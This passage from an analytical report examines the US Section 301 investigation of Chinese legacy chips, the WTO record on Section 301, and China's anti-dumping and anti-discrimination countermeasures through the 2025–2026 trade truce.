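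The 1.3 per cent figure is stronger evidence against some of USTR's claims than others. Section 301 requires a burden on American commerce, and USTR said that China "increasingly dominates" parts of the industry and that American firms are already losing sales. If that were happening on a large scale inside the United States, it should show up in a survey of American manufacturers, but it barely does. The losses could be in China or in third countries, but USTR did not quantify those in its notice either. Value is a poor measure of dependence, however, because a carmaker that lacks one cheap chip cannot finish the car, as shortages during the pandemic showed. The 66 per cent figure is more relevant to dependence, although it also overstates the danger, because a company may be able to buy the same chip from someone else.

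The ministry's figure therefore seriously weakens the claim of present harm but has little effect on the claim of future dependence. USTR's case would be stronger if it had separated the two claims.

### Section 301 at the WTO

The ministry's legal argument relies on a WTO record that is more mixed than the ministry suggests in its statement. WTO panels have considered Section 301 in two cases relevant to the chip investigation, one about the statute and one about tariffs that USTR imposed under it.

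The European Union brought the first, DS152, in the late 1990s. It objected to the law's strict time limits for American determinations and sanctions, which could expire before the WTO had finished with a dispute, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS152*. The panel found the United States in compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)*. The panel relied on American assurances that USTR would use its discretion in line with WTO rules. The ruling thus cleared the statute as written, on the condition that those assurances held, and did not approve in advance how USTR might use it.

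Jamaica, a third party in that case, made an argument that fits the chip investigation better than the European complaint did, because it concerned Section 301(b), the discretionary part of the law, under which USTR made its chip finding. According to the WTO's report of the proceedings, Jamaica argued that Section 301(b) lets the United States get, without an outside judge, results that it probably could not get from the WTO.

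China brought the second case, DS543, against tariffs that followed the technology investigation of 2017–2018. On 15 September 2020 the panel found that the tariffs broke the most-favoured-nation rule and exceeded the maximum rates the United States had agreed to, according to Stewart's *WTO Panel Decision in United States* (2020). The United States had argued that the tariffs were necessary to protect public morals, a defence it later tried again in the clean-energy case. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim* (2021) reports that the DS543 panel rejected it. Baker McKenzie's *WTO panel issues report re* records that the panel also decided the two governments had not settled the matter between themselves, even though they had signed a trade deal that January.

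The United States appealed the panel's report on 26 October 2020, according to the WTO notice *United States* (2020). The report has never become binding because there is no Appellate Body to hear the appeal, and USTR's *Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* lists the case as pending. In 2024 the ministry said that the WTO had ruled against the tariffs. The panel had done so, but the ministry did not mention the appeal.

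The United States responds that WTO rules do not cover China's practices. In January 2026, after losing the clean-energy case, USTR said it had long doubted the WTO's capacity to regulate trade in a world of "severe and sustained trade imbalances". The US argument is partly right about chips. No WTO agreement forbids a government from setting a market-share target, and a WTO panel would struggle to deal with Communist Party influence inside a private company. But the rules do cover subsidies. The United States could bring a complaint about them or impose countervailing duties, though it would have to prove the subsidy and the harm in much more detail than USTR did in its notice.

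WTO rules limit American tariffs even where they don't cover Chinese conduct. The panel in DS543 found that the tariffs broke American commitments without having to decide whether China's technology practices were fair. A new duty on Chinese chips alone would face the same objection, and the United States would need a better defence than public morals. It might invoke the security exception, since USTR's findings rely heavily on dependence in critical industries. USTR could be right that Chinese policy is "unreasonable" under American law, and the ministry could also be right that the resulting tariffs would be illegal under WTO law.

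### A tariff that starts at zero

Section 301 provides for consultations, but USTR reports that the Chinese government "declined to hold consultations regarding the investigation under this statutory framework". USTR gives no reason, and the ministry does not appear to have given one publicly. The ministry later protested the findings through the separate standing consultation mechanism between the two governments, which suggests that it objected more to the forum than to talking. Consulting under Section 301 might have looked like accepting that Chinese policy could be judged under an American statute, but that is a guess.

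USTR received 26 written comments and heard witnesses in March 2025. The American chip industry had reservations about the investigation. SIA told USTR to coordinate with allied governments and to avoid action that could "inadvertently harm our industry". The ministry had made a similar point about American businesses.

USTR's tariff took effect on 23 December 2025 at a rate of 0 per cent. It is due to rise on 23 June 2027, and USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days earlier, by 24 May. Importers will pay the tariff on top of an existing 50 per cent duty, which resulted from the same technology investigation as the tariffs in DS543.

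The list of goods does not match the investigation very well. USTR had focused on legacy chips, but the 18 tariff lines cover processors and memory chips of any generation, along with transistors, diodes, wafers and high-purity silicon. They also cover chips only when they are imported on their own. The tariffs would not apply to the Chinese chips that BIS found inside cars and appliances, although USTR had opened the case partly because of them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider requiring tariffs on products that contain Chinese chips. Customs officers would find that hard to enforce because few companies know where their chips come from.

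The accounting firm EY (2025) thinks USTR chose a zero tariff rate to avoid upsetting the trade truce the two presidents had reached that autumn. JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* points out that an unannounced rate also gives President Trump something to trade in later talks. Both readings are plausible, but they fit poorly with USTR's description of the threat as urgent.

On 25 December 2025 the ministry's spokesperson, He Yongqian, rejected the findings, said that the unilateral tariffs violate WTO rules and asked Washington to withdraw them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US additional tariff on semiconductors from China* (2025). She offered talks on an equal footing and threatened "necessary measures" if the United States persisted. MLex's *China protests planned US Section 301 tariffs on semiconductor products* (2025) also reports the protest. In Xinhua's account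 she did not repeat the 1.3 per cent or any of the other figures from the year before. Her legal claim was premature for the new tariff, because a duty of zero collects nothing and exceeds no agreed maximum, but it fits the existing 50 per cent duty much better.

USTR does not appear to have changed the chip tariff since. A Congressional Research Service brief of 20 August 2026 still described it as 0 per cent until June 2027. Separately, in January 2026 President Trump put a 25 per cent duty on certain semiconductors under Section 232, a national security law. In September his commerce secretary said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In October USTR decided to keep tariffs from Trump's first term on about $50 billion of Chinese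 goods, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. USTR has also proposed duties of up to 20 per cent on most Chinese goods in a separate case about excess capacity, but these are not yet in effect, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

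## How the objections became countermeasures

On 16 January 2025, a little over three weeks after USTR opened its chip case, MOFCOM took up a complaint from Chinese chipmakers. They said that American companies, helped by the Biden administration's subsidies, were selling legacy chips cheaply in China and harming domestic producers. Xinhua's *China to investigate U.S. exports of legacy chips* (2025) opens by saying that the ministry would launch a probe, but the spokesperson said more cautiously that the authorities would review applications from the industry under Chinese law and WTO rules, and would open investigations "based on legal procedures". In that account the ministry named no product, company or price.

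The complaint covered both subsidies and low prices. Trade law handles subsidies in countervailing-duty cases and low prices in anti-dumping cases. Only the part about prices led to a trade-remedy case.

### The anti-dumping case

Six months later, on 23 July 2025, the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association filed an anti-dumping petition on behalf of the domestic industry, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). MOFCOM opened the investigation on 13 September.

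China's anti-dumping investigation covers two kinds of analog chip made with processes of 40 nanometres and above. Analog chips handle continuous signals such as voltage, while processors handle ones and zeros. Interface chips carry data between parts of a system, and gate drivers switch power transistors on and off, such as those in an electric car's motor controls. The investigation names Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and Onsemi, and the alleged dumping margin is over 300 per cent, according to TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025). The consultancy Sinolytics puts the four companies' share of China's analog market at 41 per cent. It also points out that the 40-nanometre threshold matches Chinese factories' strengths, which would limit disruption in China if duties followed.

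MOFCOM's statement on the case cited the applicant's evidence that imports of these chips rose 37 per cent from 2022 to 2024 while their prices fell 52 per cent. The 37 per cent refers to volume, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China opens anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips*. If so, the total value of the imports fell by about a third (1.37 × 0.48 is roughly 0.66), so American companies were shipping more of these chips to China and earning less from them. Dumping could produce that pattern, but so could a general glut. Starting the comparison in 2022 also helps the applicant's case, because the pandemic shortages had pushed chip prices up.

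Chinese imports of American analog chips hit a record in July 2025, up 324.9 per cent on a year earlier, but were still small overall, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025). That surge came after the period under investigation. Imports from the United States are small even though four American companies have 41 per cent of the market, probably because many of their chips are made in factories elsewhere. A duty would apply only to chips of American origin. *商务部双轨反制出击，对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查* (蒋, 熊 and colleagues, 2025) explains that China's chip industry association advised importers in April 2025 to declare the place where the wafer was made as the origin, wherever the chip was packaged. Under that rule, a chip made in Texas and packaged in Malaysia counts as American, but an American company's chip made in Taiwan does not.

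### What a margin of 300 per cent would mean

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its "normal value", which is usually its price at home. Suppose an American company sells a gate driver for $1.00 in the United States and for $0.80 in China, on comparable terms. The dumping margin is the 20-cent gap divided by the export price, or 25 per cent. To reach 300 per cent, the company would have to sell the same chip in China for 25 cents.

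A falling price does not by itself show dumping. If a company charged $1.00 in both the United States and China in 2022 and $0.48 in both in 2024, its Chinese price fell by 52 per cent but its dumping margin is zero. The price fall is relevant to whether the imports pushed down Chinese producers' prices and injured them, which is a separate question. The ministry must find dumping, injury and a causal link between them before it can impose a duty.

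The 300 per cent margin is an allegation, and the ministry does not appear to have published a margin of its own. The figure depends heavily on which home price the petitioner used. Chips cost far more in small lots from a distributor than in bulk, so comparing an American distributor's price with a Chinese bulk price could produce a huge margin even without dumping. Companies could correct such figures in their replies to questionnaires, which MOFCOM issued to exporters, Chinese producers and importers on 22 October with 37 days to reply, according to Global Times' *Chinese Commerce Ministry distributes questionnaires for anti-dumping probe* (2025). If a company fails to answer properly, the ministry may rule on the "best information available", which can include the petitioner's numbers.

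This calculation does not include subsidies, so a company with a large CHIPS Act grant could have a margin of zero. MOFCOM does run anti-subsidy cases against American goods. It imposes anti-subsidy duties of 34.2 to 37.7 per cent on n-propanol, an industrial solvent, alongside anti-dumping duties of more than 250 per cent, and it extended both for five years in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to extend anti-dumping, anti-subsidy tariffs on US NPA imports* (2026). It does not appear to have opened an anti-subsidy case on chips.

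The ministry has given no reason for leaving the subsidies out, but they would have been hard to blame for the alleged price decline. The decline is measured from 2022, and as of October that year the US Commerce Department had not yet awarded any CHIPS money.

### The anti-discrimination case

The CHIPS Act does appear in the other investigation that MOFCOM opened on 13 September. The ministry relied on three articles of China's Foreign Trade Law. Article 7 allows China to take "corresponding measures" against a country that applies discriminatory trade bans, restrictions or similar measures to China. Article 36 lets the ministry investigate, alone or with other departments. Article 37 covers the methods, such as questionnaires and hearings, and provides for a published report or ruling at the end.

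The formal notice, MOFCOM's *商务部:就美国对华集成电路领域相关措施发起反歧视立案调查* (2025), lists four groups of American measures:

1. Tariffs on Chinese goods, including chips, that the United States has imposed or will impose as a result of Section 301 investigations since 2018.
2. Export controls since 2022 on chips and chipmaking equipment, and limits on "US persons" taking part in Chinese chip projects.
3. Restrictions under the CHIPS Act and its rules on companies' and individuals' trade and investment in China.
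4. Guidance from May 2025 that restricts the use of advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, and the use of American AI chips to train Chinese models.

The words "will impose" in the first item allow it to cover the legacy-chip tariff, which USTR did not announce until December. The third item is about the guardrails and does not mention the subsidies themselves. It is easy to miss because MOFCOM's accompanying English statement named only Section 301 and export controls. A final clause covers any other discriminatory measure at any stage of the chip business, from design to packaging.

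This procedure suits the ministry's complaint about the guardrails much better than the WTO does. Under Article 7 the ministry has to show discrimination "in trade", but it does not have to bring the guardrails under a particular GATT rule or persuade a panel. It opens the case, gathers the evidence and rules on it, which is very close to what it dislikes about Section 301. 蒋, 熊 and their colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, neutrally describe the case as a "unilateral" investigation (单边调查). The ministry gave the American government 30 days to request consultations, much as USTR had offered China consultations, which China declined. There is no sign that Washington accepted.

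China had used the procedure once before, against Canada. In 2024 Canada announced an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric vehicles and 25 per cent on Chinese steel and aluminium. MOFCOM opened an anti-discrimination case that September and ruled against Canada on 8 March 2025. It found that the Canadian policy was aimed at China from the start, that Chinese companies had no proper chance to object, and that the tariffs applied only to Chinese goods. Twelve days later China put 100 per cent duties on Canadian rapeseed oil, oilcake and peas, and 25 per cent on pork and seafood.

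The Canadian case shows that retaliation does not have to target the industry in dispute, so an adverse ruling on American chip policy could lead to tariffs on soybeans. 蒋 and colleagues also suggest that, even without a ruling, the ministry could use evidence from the chip case for a later list of chip countermeasures, and Chinese companies could use it in lawsuits or to support a WTO complaint.

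### Industry complaint or bargaining chip?

The ministry presents both cases as lawful. It says it opened the anti-dumping investigation because an injured industry applied for one, and the anti-discrimination investigation because American measures single out China. The dates give the first claim some support. The industry had been complaining since January and filed its petition seven weeks before the ministry acted on it.

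Others focused on that week's events. The United States had just added 23 more companies based in China to its entity list, which restricts exports to them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was about to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in Madrid. Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025), a Bloomberg report, said the cases set up a tense opening for the meeting. According to Feng's *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector* (2025), the talks began the next day. MOFCOM's own statement on the anti-dumping case supports the political reading. It starts with American export controls and the "suppression" of China's chip and AI industries, and doesn't mention the price of interface chips until the second paragraph.

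The two readings are compatible, because a government can act on an industry's real grievance and still choose to do so on the Saturday before a negotiation. The legal reading fits the anti-dumping case better, because that case has a petitioner, a defined product and a test that the American companies could pass. The anti-discrimination case has no named petitioner, and three of its four items dated from 2022 or earlier, so nothing in the law explains why it had to begin on 13 September.

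China's restrictions on mineral exports were part of a separate dispute. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in response to American export controls, before USTR had opened the legacy-chip case. MOFCOM suspended the ban from 9 November 2025 until 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). The mineral and chip disputes are probably easy to confuse because the suspension came during the same truce that was supposed to end the chip investigations.

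### The truce

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Two days later the White House published its version of the deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariff by ten percentage points and suspend several other measures, including a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of listed companies. In return, China would "terminate" its investigations of American chip companies and their suppliers, anti-dumping cases among them. SupplyChainBrain (2025) reported that, according to an American official, this also covered the antitrust cases against Nvidia and Qualcomm.

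The White House did not mention the anti-discrimination case by name. That case targets government measures rather than companies, so the sentence about chip investigations does not clearly cover it. In the same document, the White House also said that China will suspend or remove "all of the retaliatory non-tariff countermeasures" taken since 4 March 2025. That might cover the case, depending on whether an investigation that has not yet led to anything counts as a countermeasure.

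MOFCOM does not appear to have made the same promise about chips in public. The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately comment on the American version (Lowenkron, 2025, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*). The law firm Pillsbury sets the American text beside Chinese wording about export controls, which China would "suspend" for one year, a much weaker word than "terminate".

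The ministry then carried out its commitments. It lifted the restrictions it had placed on some American companies in March and kept those from April suspended. It also stopped enforcing a measure against American optical fibre, according to Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal* (2025). These steps did not include the chip cases, which are also absent from the headings for China's truce measures in a Shenzhen government bulletin of 17 November, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025). Those headings include port fees, rare earths and soybeans.

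The optical fibre measure is the most telling item on the list. MOFCOM imposed it on 4 September 2025 to stop American exporters from avoiding an anti-dumping duty, after a trade-remedy investigation that Chinese producers had requested. Two months later it dropped the measure as part of a deal between the two presidents. A measure meant only to protect an injured industry would have stayed in place until the injury stopped. This shows that the ministry will trade such a case away, though not that it opened the chip cases as leverage.

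### What happened at the deadline

The anti-dumping investigation was due to end by 13 September 2026. Chinese rules give the ministry twelve months and allow up to six more in special circumstances, so an extension could have run to March 2027. No ruling, extension or termination has come to light. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips* (2025) lists the September date as an estimate for the final determination and gives no date for a preliminary one.

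The trackers don't show whether the case ended. The last event in Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025) is the close of the questionnaire period on 28 November 2025, four weeks after the White House said the case would end, but this may mean only that a scheduled date passed. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) shows no duty and no revocation. Global Trade Alert also lists no outcome for the anti-discrimination case, which should normally have finished by 13 December 2025, but that entry dates from the day the case opened.

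The silence is unusual for the ministry. It opened an anti-dumping case on pecans from the United States and Mexico twelve days after the chip case, and on 10 September 2026 it extended the pecan case to 25 March 2027, citing its complexity, according to Xinhua's *商务部：延长对原产于墨西哥和美国的进口碧根果反倾销调查期限* (2026). On 7 September, only eight months into another case, it issued a preliminary ruling against Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, with margins of 80.8 to 99.2 per cent, according to Xinhua's *商务部：初步认定原产于日本的二氯二氢硅存在倾销* (2026).

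The most likely explanation is that the ministry shelved the chip case under the truce without announcing it, though it may have published a notice that drew no attention. The market had also changed by July 2026, when Texas Instruments reported its first analog price rises in years and strong demand from carmakers (Chen, 2026, *Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices*). The alleged dumping took place in 2024, so later prices would not disprove the charge. But a heavy duty in late 2026 would have raised costs for Chinese carmakers that were already paying more for chips.

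### Restraint and new investigations in 2026

The truce did not stop MOFCOM from investigating the United States. On 27 March 2026 it opened two "trade barrier" investigations, one into American measures that affect supply chains and the other into barriers to trade in green products. The ministry's preliminary evidence included bans on high-tech exports to China and curbs on investment "in key sectors". This overlaps heavily with the anti-discrimination case, so even if the ministry has quietly dropped that case, it is still investigating much the same subject. On 30 September it extended both investigations to 27 December, according to Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026).

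The ministry was slower to retaliate. On 23 July the United States imposed duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 trading partners after a Section 301 investigation into forced labour, with China at the higher rate. Four days later the ministry called the action "a textbook act of unilateralism and protectionism" (Xu, 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*). It announced no countermeasure but reserved the right to act later. It noted that Washington had promised to cap tariffs on Chinese goods at 20 per cent, a limit the new duty did not exceed. The ministry had also objected to USTR's legacy-chip tariff in December 2025 without retaliating, but that duty was zero, whereas importers had to pay the July tariff.

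In September the two governments agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November China announced the details. It would keep a 24 per cent tariff on American goods suspended, continue to charge 10 per cent, and leave port fees and restrictions on 27 American entities on hold (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). USTR extended 178 exclusions from its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods to the same date. The Chinese measures do not include the chip investigations.

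Washington had repeatedly said it would use Section 301 to replace emergency tariffs that had been ruled invalid, and China's tariff commission warned that it would watch what followed and adjust China's own tariffs accordingly. USTR's proposed duties of up to 20 per cent over Chinese "overcapacity" are an obvious case for such an adjustment. If Washington added them in full to the 12.5 per cent from July, the total would be well above the ceiling the ministry cited when it held back.
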